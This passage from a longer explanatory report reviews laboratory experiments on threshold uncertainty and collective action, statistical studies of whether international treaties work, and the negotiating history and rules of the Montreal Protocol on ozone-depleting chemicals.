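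Free riding does not explain all of this. Under equal odds, the best total for the group was only €100, because each euro given leaves less money to protect. Groups that knew the odds came very close to that on average, and a group that gave exactly €100 would still have suffered a catastrophe more than half the time. The shortfall under unknown odds is harder to justify, but the evidence that the missing odds caused it is weaker. After allowing for first-round contributions and proposals, Dannenberg and colleagues found no clear difference between known and unknown odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) cites some experiments in which groups did better with known odds and others that found no significant effect.

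Players' first-round contributions predicted the outcome better than their proposals did. When the odds were unknown, the group that contributed least gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that contributed most gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Forty per cent of the players in that version said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold. Early contributions may have reassured people who were willing to give if others did. Some groups may also simply have had more generous members, who gave more throughout.

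### Warnings that arrive midway

Scientists may learn more about a tipping point as it gets closer, for instance by detecting a loss of resilience in an ecosystem. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning can help a group that began with wide uncertainty. Its 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played a similar ten-round game with $40 each. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups facing uncertainty unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–156 or $108–132.

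On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 per cent for groups that remained uncertain. The vaguer warning did not help, as groups that received it had a 38 per cent chance. The more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, and those groups had a 61 per cent chance. With only ten groups in each version, however, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be random variation.

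Groups that received the precise warning also aimed for the middle of the range instead of its safe end. A total of $132, or $22 per player instead of $20, would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

The 42 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe is far higher than in the chip game, where catastrophe was nearly certain. Repeated rounds may have helped, since players could see what others gave and respond. But much of the difference comes from the range of possible thresholds. When the threshold can be as low as zero, a group that gives $100 has a 42 per cent chance of having given enough. In the chip game the threshold was at least 100, so a group that bought 77 chips had no chance.

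A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than everyone thought and takes more effort to avoid. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) studied this online with 750 people, using 25 groups of five for each version of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens. The low threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, and the high one was 150. In the uncertain versions, the threshold could be up to 50 tokens higher or lower.

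At the low threshold, uncertainty had no significant effect on how much groups contributed. All of the groups that knew the threshold gave at least 100 tokens, as did 80 per cent of those that did not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This result goes against the earlier experiments, and Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games. In their model, a group acting in its common interest would give about 119 tokens under uncertainty, so cooperative players had no reason to cut back. Uncertainty was still dangerous, because a group that gave exactly 100 tokens was safe if the threshold was 100 but had an even chance of catastrophe if it could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

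At the high threshold, uncertainty did reduce contributions. Sixty-four per cent of the groups that knew the threshold was 150 reached it, compared with 28 per cent of those told only that it lay between 100 and 200. More than a third of the groups that knew the threshold still failed, which suggests that precise science may not be enough when the required effort is very large.

The remaining groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They gave much more in the second half, but only 28 and 36 per cent of them, respectively, reached 150 tokens, which was not significantly better than groups that had faced the uncertain high threshold from the start. They had little room left to catch up, because a group that had given 60 tokens by the halfway point needed 90 more and could give at most 100 in the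 remaining rounds.

Pledges made halfway through predicted a group's final total better than those made at the start. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries should have to submit new climate pledges whenever they receive a precise enough warning.

### From students to states

These experiments are best at showing whether people respond to a change in incentives, since the researchers mostly assigned groups at random. Threshold uncertainty made success less likely in Germany, in Australia and online, with the weakest effect where the required effort was modest. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism in the theory is real, but it is a poor guide to how often governments would fail, because the researchers chose the prices, losses and ranges. Nobody knows whether a range of 100 tokens is wider or narrower, in any meaningful sense, than the uncertainty countries face over climate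 change.

Governments have a harder task than the students in some respects. The players all believed the range the experimenters announced, while governments may dispute the science. Most of the games also used identical players. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni 2017), groups of six negotiated cuts to meet known targets that became stricter over time. All the groups of equal players agreed by the fourth round, compared with 79 per cent of groups with two rich and four poor players, though the difference could be due to chance. The rich players' behaviour seemed to matter most. Across the versions with unequal players, groups that agreed early had an average of 1.7 rich players who offered at least a proportionate cut from the outset, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. The number of poor players who did so made no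 clear difference.

Students also decide for themselves, whereas negotiators answer to people at home. Feige and colleagues cite an experiment in which team members elected one player to contribute on their behalf, and total contributions fell. If elected governments behave the same way, experiments with individual players may overestimate how much they would cooperate.

On the other hand, the students in the chip game exchanged one set of numbers, made one decision, and could lose only money the experimenters had given them. Governments negotiate for years, deal with one another on many issues, and might take more care when lives are at stake. They can also write penalties into a treaty. None of the threshold games described here let players punish those who gave too little, so cooperation depended entirely on fear of the catastrophe. A treaty backed by trade restrictions would not have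 to rely on that fear alone.

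## Statistical comparisons of many treaties

Researchers who compare treaties statistically can study real governments dealing with real problems, which laboratory experimenters cannot. But they can't assign treaties at random, so they have to allow for differences between the treaties, the states that join them and the problems they address. Two projects built data sets on environmental regimes from expert judgements, and a third team pooled published statistical studies of treaties on subjects from child labour to trade. The first two found that many regimes make a difference, while the third found that most treaties have failed to achieve their aims.

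### Turning regimes into data

The Oslo-Seattle project, led by Edward Miles and Arild Underdal, covered 14 regimes, all but two of them environmental. That is too few for statistics, so the team split the regimes into components, or into periods before and after a major change. This produced 44 cases, 37 of which they could use. The researchers wrote case histories and used them to score 33 variables, including how malign the problem was and how well the parties understood it. They measured success by how far behaviour had changed from what would have happened without the regime, and by how close the result came to the collective optimum.

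Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn used the second data set, the International Regimes Database, for a 2006 book. It divides 23 environmental regimes into 92 elements and has more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded 80 of the elements, and one expert coded each of the other 12, for a total of 172 codings. This total overstates the independent evidence, because most elements were coded twice and many belong to the same regime. The coders recorded whether a problem had improved and, separately, how much they thought the regime had contributed. They did not compare the result with a collective optimum, so a regime could score well while leaving much of the problem unsolved.

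Young reports that regimes changed behaviour in half of the 37 cases in the Oslo-Seattle data, and played a significant part in solving the problem in 35 per cent. Young also reports that regimes in the database had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem had improved. That figure leaves out cases where the problem stayed the same or grew worse, so it is not a success rate for all regimes. The coders also found 80 instances in which states met or exceeded a regime's requirements, and gave the regime a large share of the credit in 52.

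### Malign problems and poorly understood ones

Underdal estimated that when a regime with high capacity dealt with a fairly well-understood problem that was not malign, the odds of a marked improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, or about 95 per cent. When a regime with low capacity faced a malign and highly uncertain problem, the odds were 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. "Capacity" combines the regime's institutions, the balance of power among the parties, and the skill and energy of the leading negotiators. There were only 37 cases, so scoring a few of them differently could change these odds considerably.

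The comparison changes three conditions at once, so it can't show which of them matters most. When Underdal looked at them separately, malignancy alone was not decisive, contrary to the team's expectations. Parties with conflicting interests could still make progress if they understood the problem well. Results were much worse when a problem was both malign and poorly understood. One plausible reason is that a government facing high costs can use scientific doubt to argue for waiting. Similarly, groups in the threshold experiments cooperated much better when they knew the danger point, although Underdal measured understanding of the whole problem.

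Breitmeier and colleagues, who include leaders of both projects, compared the two data sets in 2011. They calculated how strongly each factor went with success after allowing for each of the other factors in turn. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship, and 0 would be none. Their average results were:

| Factor | Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | Oslo-Seattle: problem solving | Database: contribution to compliance | Database: contribution to improving the problem |
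|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the problem | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malignancy | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power favouring pushers | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Poor understanding is associated with worse results on all four measures. Malignancy is only weakly related to success in the Oslo-Seattle data, but in the database it matters about as much as poor understanding. The database only partly supports the idea that the two are especially harmful together. Breitmeier and colleagues found a similar but weaker combined effect on whether regimes helped to improve a problem, and no combined effect on compliance.

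The evidence for scientific knowledge is stronger than for any other factor in the table, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Regimes often pay for research and monitoring, so a successful regime may produce the understanding that goes with its success. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that improved knowledge were much more likely to change behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.59. Experts who know that a regime succeeded may also remember the science as clearer than it was.

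### Pushers, voting and demanding rules

The two data sets seem to conflict over power. When power favoured the pushers, regimes did better in the Oslo-Seattle data but slightly worse in the database. Part of the disagreement comes from the coding. Where the two projects scored the same regime differently, the database coders gave the pushers the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time.

Another explanation is that pushers' power matters mainly when interests conflict, because states that already want the same thing do not need a powerful country to press them. In the database, the correlation between pushers' power and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests were most opposed and −0.14 where they largely agreed. But Breitmeier and colleagues report in a footnote that the pattern reversed when they measured malignancy by the incentive to defect instead. This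 weakens the explanation considerably.

Voting rules seem to matter less than critics of international cooperation often suppose. Many regimes that required consensus or unanimity still achieved their goals. Majority voting was associated with slightly better results in most of the comparisons, but the evidence is thin because only 12 per cent of the Oslo-Seattle cases and 18 per cent of those in the database used it. In separate work on the Oslo-Seattle data, Underdal found that moving from consensus to a qualified majority helped mainly where pushers held more power, which makes sense because pushers benefit from a majority vote only if they can assemble a majority.

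In the database, regimes with deep (demanding) and dense (covering many activities) rules contributed more both to compliance and to improving the problem. Some of this is close to true by definition, because a rule that requires nothing new cannot contribute much to compliance. Legally binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to improving the problem. Young suggests that states often accept weaker terms to get a binding agreement. High compliance was also associated with smaller contributions to improving the problem, which is a further reason not to treat compliance as success.

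Regimes in the database that relied on helping states comply did about as well as those that relied on enforcement. This does not settle the dispute over whether states comply because of penalties or because others help them.

### The search for combinations

An average correlation can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others. Breitmeier and colleagues therefore also used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions. They reduced each factor to a yes or no, such as whether the parties understood the problem well. They then grouped the cases with the same answers and compared their outcomes. If the other conditions in a combination led to success whether or not the problem was malign, they could drop malignancy from that combination.

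In the Oslo-Seattle data, one such combination that led to changes in behaviour was a well-understood problem, majority voting and a distribution of power that favoured the pushers. The same combination appeared in the analysis of malign problems alone, where it also led to high scores for problem solving. For problems that were not malign, good understanding and majority voting could be enough without powerful pushers.

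Good understanding of the problem was part of every combination of conditions linked to success in the database, and of all but one in the Oslo-Seattle project. It was not sufficient, since several combinations linked to failure in the database also included it. This is probably the clearest result from the two projects, but some of the combinations rest on very few cases, and a combination can change when researchers move the cutoff between yes and no.

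The statistical models also failed to predict decline, which matters for any regime meant to last. They missed every occasion on which a regime became less effective, though they correctly predicted between 55 and 82 per cent of the occasions on which one became more effective, depending on the measure. So the factors that help a regime improve may do little to explain why one decays.

### The review of 224 studies

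The most pessimistic evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). This systematic review found 224 studies that had estimated the effects of treaties statistically, then pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that many treaties in these fields have either failed or had too little rigorous study to show a benefit. The title of the original paper covers only failure, which is very different from a lack of evidence.

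The team also compared four kinds of provision in treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Enforcement, which Poirier and Hoffman define as provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. The team had planned this comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The protocol also counted public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, however, so the category may have become narrower by the time of the results.

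This agrees with the theory that treaties on malign problems need penalties. Inspection may still be useful, since members cannot penalise secret cheating without it. The review also compared what treaties provide for, which is weak evidence of whether inspectors could see what mattered.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects. Poirier told Nautilus, a science magazine, that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because the members were already like-minded or felt more accountable. Poirier and Hoffman also suggest that terms weaken as negotiators accommodate more countries. This is discouraging for diffuse risks, because a treaty among so few countries may leave most sources uncontrolled.

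Studies also found larger effects when they measured from when a treaty was signed than from when states later ratified it or it took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour by spreading norms before the law applies. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties after they had already decided to act.

### Why the verdicts differ

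Hoffman and colleagues asked a harder question than the two earlier projects. An expert who judges that a regime made a moderate contribution can record a success even if the problem remains serious. A statistical study detects an effect only if the outcome, such as emissions or child mortality, differs clearly from what the researchers would otherwise expect, so it can miss a real but small effect, especially when the data are noisy. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* distinguishes the effect of the policies a treaty recommends from the effect of adopting the treaty. Tobacco taxes may reduce smoking wherever governments introduce them, but the treaty deserves credit only for taxes that governments would not have introduced without it.

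The pooled figures show how clearly researchers detected effects in the intended direction, but they are a poor guide to how large those effects were. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If a treaty is estimated to cut emissions by 4 per cent with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the Z-statistic is 2. The same cut estimated from four times as much data would typically have a standard error of 1 percentage point and a Z-statistic of 4.

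The two kinds of study also use different counterfactuals. In the earlier projects, experts imagined what would have happened without the regime, and may have given too much credit to institutions they had spent years studying. Statistical researchers often compare members with non-members, or the same countries before and after joining. This relies less on expert judgment but can miss benefits that spread to non-members. Suppose a treaty leads companies in member states to develop a cheap substitute, and non-members then buy it as well. Emissions fall everywhere, so a comparison between members and non-members shows little effect. If almost every country joins, few non-members remain for comparison.

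Finally, the treaties differ in how able and willing other countries are to punish a breach. In a trade dispute, such as the one over American steel tariffs, partners can aim their retaliation at the offender. Other countries rarely lose money when a government mistreats its own citizens, so they have less reason to punish a breach of a human rights treaty. The average across all the non-trade treaties is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an environmental regime with strong trade restrictions. The two earlier projects are more relevant to diffuse risks, but their results depend much more on expert opinion.

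### States choose their treaties

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose five countries plan to cut a pollutant by 30 per cent anyway, and five others plan no cut. If a treaty then requires a 30 per cent cut and only the first five join, members will cut 30 percentage points more than non-members, even though the treaty changed nothing. This selection bias arises because the treaty only screened countries by their existing intentions.

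The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that such screening explained much of the apparent effect of one set of international monetary commitments. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection bias is a serious problem but replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. In the example, the members might have planned to cut by 20 per cent but cut by 30 because of the treaty. Screening would then account for 20 points of the difference and constraint for 10. Simmons and Hopkins also criticised von Stein's statistical method for relying on strong assumptions, and argued that selection bias explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's earlier ones.

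Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Hoffman and colleagues found that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, these associations may partly reflect which governments joined and when. Monitors have also applied stricter standards over time, which can make a country's record look worse even when its conduct has not changed. There is also fairly little evidence on the convention. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, identifies only one earlier quantitative analysis of the convention's effects, which found a weak benefit for one childhood vaccine and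 none for another.

States choose the design of a treaty as well as whether to join it, and Mitchell argues that this causes a deeper difficulty. A fairly small number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species. That difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce and also influenced which enforcement provisions negotiators chose. If the ozone treaty performs better, a researcher cannot tell how much is due to its provisions and how much to the small number of factories. Controlling for the difficulty of the problem does not fully separate the two, because that difficulty affects both the treaty's design and its results.

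The objection applies to all three bodies of work. Miles and Underdal deliberately chose regimes that dealt with different kinds of problem, which helps make the sample representative but makes the effect of design harder to isolate. In Hoffman's review, states may have accepted penalties mainly where they expected to comply, so enforcement would accompany success without causing it. Mitchell recommends comparing treaties on nearly identical problems, such as the several regimes that manage tuna fishing on the high seas. Young believes that design often matters more than whether a problem is benign or malign, noting that friendly states managed Atlantic tuna poorly while Cold War rivals created a successful regime for Antarctica. His comparison is open to Mitchell's objection because the two problems are very different.

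### Newer studies

Researchers have recently tried to deal with selection by building better comparisons. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) followed six international environmental organisations and the countries they worked in from 2008 to 2018. Air pollution from fine particles fell in a country when the organisations active there performed better, and the result held after allowing for countries' choice of which organisations to join. But the effect was small. Predicted pollution was about 26.3 units with the worst-performing organisation and 25.5 with the best, a difference of 3 per cent. Organisations that were more independent of their member governments in practice had better results. The study covers organisations that run programmes, not whole regimes, so it bears only indirectly on treaties that require countries to cut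 back.

Ngo and Tiwari describe the earlier evidence on climate treaties and emissions as inconclusive, partly because countries ratified at different times. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, addresses selection with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of non-members whose past emissions closely match those of a member. The later emissions of this combination provide an estimate of what the member would have emitted had it not joined. The paper finds no detectable effect of joining the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, its Doha Amendment of 2012 or the Paris Agreement of 2015. It concludes that the Kyoto and Paris treaties have not lowered emissions, which is a stronger claim than a failure to detect an effect can justify.

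The same method did find a sharp fall in emissions under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the ozone treaty, so it can detect a large effect. The countries that joined were similar to those in the Paris Agreement, so differences in membership probably do not explain the contrast. The paper attributes it to enforcement. Members of the ozone treaty can deny specific benefits to a country that defects. Members of the climate treaties can respond only by cutting their own emissions less, which hurts everyone.

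Mitchell's objection still applies. Hydrofluorocarbons come from a limited range of products, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, while carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of an economy. The makers of these products had also already changed gases under the ozone treaty. The Kigali result is good evidence that a treaty can cut emissions of an industrial gas, but it cannot show how much of the cut was due to the penalties and how much to the problem being easier.

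## History of the ozone treaty: from disputed warning to binding cuts

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required its industrialised members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. Papers from the time show that nobody had yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when delegates adopted the treaty. However, people who cite the protocol as a model often say that governments acted because scientists had settled the question. If that were true, governments facing another disputed risk might have to wait until the experts agreed.

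### From a theory to a convention without cuts

CFCs do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability was dangerous. Because CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

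Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can start again, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

The argument rested on theory and a few laboratory results, as the political scientist Ian Rowlands recounts in *International Regime Formation*. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed it in 1976 and predicted an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 20 per cent. It thought some regulation would almost certainly become necessary but did not recommend an immediate ban. The *New York Times* reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

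The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries, including Canada, Norway and Sweden, took similar steps. British experts were less worried. The chairman of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution said in 1977 that, at worst, ten more years of CFC production would increase ultraviolet light by about as much as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. The American manufacturer DuPont said, correctly, in 1979 that nobody had detected any ozone loss.

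The academy's estimate of the eventual loss rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, as scientists improved their data and models. An international committee's estimates fell similarly. Anyone following the science in early 1985 had reason to think the danger was fading.

In March of that year, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not agree to any cuts. The Americans wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, which the European Community opposed, and the Japanese and Soviet governments wanted proof before they accepted regulation. The delegates would acknowledge only a "possibility" that CFCs affected the ozone layer. But they planned a series of workshops and further talks, so governments already had a forum when new evidence emerged.

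### An ozone hole with three explanations

Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing each spring to about 40 per cent below its 1960s levels. No model had predicted this. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later told the US Senate that satellites had not revealed the collapse because their computers rejected readings so far below the expected range (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

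The British scientists suspected chlorine from CFCs, but scientists were still debating two other theories. One was that nitrogen compounds produced by a burst of solar activity were responsible. The other was that changing winds were bringing ozone-poor air up from below, so the ozone was only being moved around. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), an account based on declassified documents, presents the British scientists' suspicion as an established finding.

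*Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987) described the debate a month before the Montreal meeting. An expedition in 1986 had found very little nitrogen dioxide inside the hole, which ruled out the solar theory. It had also found between 0.5 and 2 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, compared with about 0.01 over North America. Some chemists considered this virtual proof of the chlorine theory. But the expedition had measured from a single place, which was not enough to test the wind theory. Ozone had also declined further north, where the icy clouds that the chlorine theory required did not form. Supporters of the rival theories had shouted at each other at a meeting in June. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist in charge of the research programme, said, "We don't know if it's chemistry, we don't know if it's dynamics."

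The negotiators knew this. When American officials sought authority to negotiate in November 1986, they wrote that the science was too uncertain for any firm conclusion about a safe level of emissions. Their request is attached to a briefing by Benedick (1987), *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), went further in testimony drafted for a Senate hearing in May 1987. According to the draft, decisions so far had assumed that too little was known to say whether CFCs had caused the hole, though early evidence suggested that chlorine played a role. The draft is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a digitised folder of White House papers on ozone.

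The delegates adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. That day, a research aircraft flying from Chile into the ozone hole recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply as ozone fell. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, describes this as some of the most compelling evidence against CFCs. Scientists announced their first results two weeks later. They blamed a combination of CFCs and the peculiar Antarctic weather but said it was too early for final conclusions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Antarctica’s Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever* (1987).

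The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists from ten countries, provided stronger confirmation on 15 March 1988. It reported that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. The US Senate had consented to ratification the day before, according to Levitsky's memo *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

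In 1987 scientists largely agreed that continued growth in CFC emissions would eventually thin the ozone layer. About 150 of them had produced a three-volume assessment published in 1986, and a meeting of modellers in April 1987 strengthened this consensus. But the agreement was about a prediction. As Benedick told the Senate, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions.

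Benedick also recalled that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations. He was speaking 18 years later, but Thomas's draft supports him. The hole may still have helped build political support for the treaty. A New Zealand newspaper report from August 1987, *Protocol expected to help save ozone* (Papers Past), said that concern about the hole had hastened the treaty. Governments could feel more urgency without knowing the cause, although no document can show how much this mattered.

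### The argument in Washington

When talks resumed in December 1986, the Americans proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The European Community would accept a cut of 20 per cent. Benedick blames the influence of European chemical companies, and says his team once came across official Community instructions on the letterhead of a French producer. In April 1987 the chairman of the talks circulated a compromise of a freeze, a 20 per cent cut and then a further 30 per cent.

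By then the American government was divided. Officials led by the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, questioned the science and opposed the second cut. The Council of Economic Advisers had at first doubted the need for regulation, but in May it weakened their case by estimating that the freeze and first cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. It estimated that the second cut would prevent another 79,000 deaths and thought that this cut was probably worthwhile too. In draft testimony, an EPA official estimated that a 30 per cent cut in the two main CFCs would cost around $700 million up to 2000, but warned that the figures could change.

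These estimates may help explain why governments succeeded where students facing an unknown threshold mostly failed. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before it crossed an unforeseen threshold of about two parts per billion. The negotiators therefore knew less about the danger point than the students did. But the economists found that gradual harm alone justified the cuts, so their case did not depend on knowing where a catastrophe would begin.

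American companies could also face regulation without a treaty. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to decide whether to restrict CFCs further. The Clean Air Act set a low standard of proof for new restrictions. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with an automatic cut of at least half. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that if the talks failed, the United States might have to impose controls on its own industry alone, the worst outcome for American firms and consumers. The main industry group had already dropped its opposition to any limits in 1986.

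Downs and colleagues' claim that the treaty was shallow is probably right about the first cut for the United States, but the second went deeper. Shultz wrote that American industry could absorb the 20 per cent cut with existing products and methods, but would need substitutes for the next 30 per cent. It is harder to credit the treaty with all of the American reductions because the court order made some regulation likely anyway.

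President Reagan met his cabinet on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported. The National Security Archive says his reasons remain something of a mystery. Shultz's lobbying, the economists' figures and the weakness of Reagan's conservative allies during the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales may all have contributed.

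### How the rules work

The treaty limits what countries produce and consume, rather than what they emit. Nobody could measure the gas leaking from millions of refrigerators, but governments could count what left a fairly small number of factories and crossed their borders. For each member, the treaty defines

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as having consumed 70. Production excludes any amount the country destroys by an approved method. Separate limits on production and consumption spread the burden between countries that make the chemicals and those that buy them. With a limit on production alone, exporting countries could have met their targets by supplying their own users first and stopping exports.

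Members multiply each tonne by the chemical's power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8, so cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-11 counts the same as cutting 125 tonnes of CFC-113. The limit applies to the total for a group of chemicals, so each country can start with whichever uses are cheapest to replace.

The State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to all American embassies, sets out the original terms. Consumption of five CFCs would freeze at its 1986 level from July 1989, then fall 20 per cent below that level by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999. Consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, would be frozen but not cut. The treaty would take effect only once at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The United States, Japan and the European Community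 made and used about 90 per cent of the chemicals, so the treaty could not start without most of the large users, and no government would be bound by it alone.

Members also had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. From 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. In the earlier example, if the 50 tonnes of exports went to non-members, the country's consumption would be 120 tonnes instead of 70.

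American diplomats began using these trade rules to put pressure on other countries within a month of the Montreal meeting. In a cable, they asked US embassies in newly industrialising countries to explain how the treaty would affect planned CFC factories and to discourage investment in them, since the market would shrink. The cable mentioned a plant that Tunisia hoped to build to supply its region. This fits the theory that trade restrictions influence countries' decisions to join, though the cable records only what the Americans intended, not how other governments responded.

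Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. This allowance was generous for populous countries, since one with a billion people could have used up to 300,000 tonnes a year. American officials had worried in May that the concessions under discussion could double the world production ceiling if countries used them in full.

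The members review the limits at least every four years, after panels of independent experts report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. They can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the original rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The change binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it.

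Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which takes much longer and binds only the countries that ratify it. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that 22 of the 198 members had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, ten years after governments adopted it.

The members soon used both procedures. In October 1988 scientists advised that the Antarctic hole would persist unless emissions of the controlled CFCs fell by at least 85 per cent, far more than the treaty required. Thomas had called for a complete phase-out the month before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000 and extended the treaty's controls to two widely used solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the CFC deadline forward to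 1996. The treaty initially covered eight chemicals and eventually covered more than 90.

The proof came too late for the Montreal negotiations but in time for London. It also gave governments a target. The hole had appeared when chlorine passed two parts per billion, and the concentration had since reached three, so it had to fall back to two or lower. Governments would then have known roughly where the threshold lay, which in theory makes cooperation easier. But substitutes were also becoming available, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much the new science mattered.

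### Paying developing countries to switch

Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." India sent only a silent observer to Montreal. China took part and seemed pleased with the result, but did not sign at the meeting. Even with longer deadlines, developing countries would still have to pay for new equipment and more expensive chemicals. According to a report by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an American government research centre, many of them were waiting for concrete help before joining.

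At the London meeting, the parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into it, and it covers the agreed extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator maker was going to spend $1 million modernising its factory, and doing so without CFCs costs $3 million, the fund would pay the extra $2 million. A committee with equal numbers of members from industrialised and developing countries approves the projects, so neither group controls the money alone.

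The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This is roughly what Barrett's theory predicts when countries differ in what they stand to gain. But by then both countries also faced losing trade with nearly every major producer, so we cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the trade restrictions. By 2010 all 142 developing countries had ended their use of CFCs and halons, according to the International Science Council (2022), which represents scientific organisations.

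The fund now pays mainly for replacing the remaining ozone-depleting chemicals and for reducing hydrofluorocarbons. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 the members met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, 28 per cent less. allAfrica reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the other $335 million is carried over.

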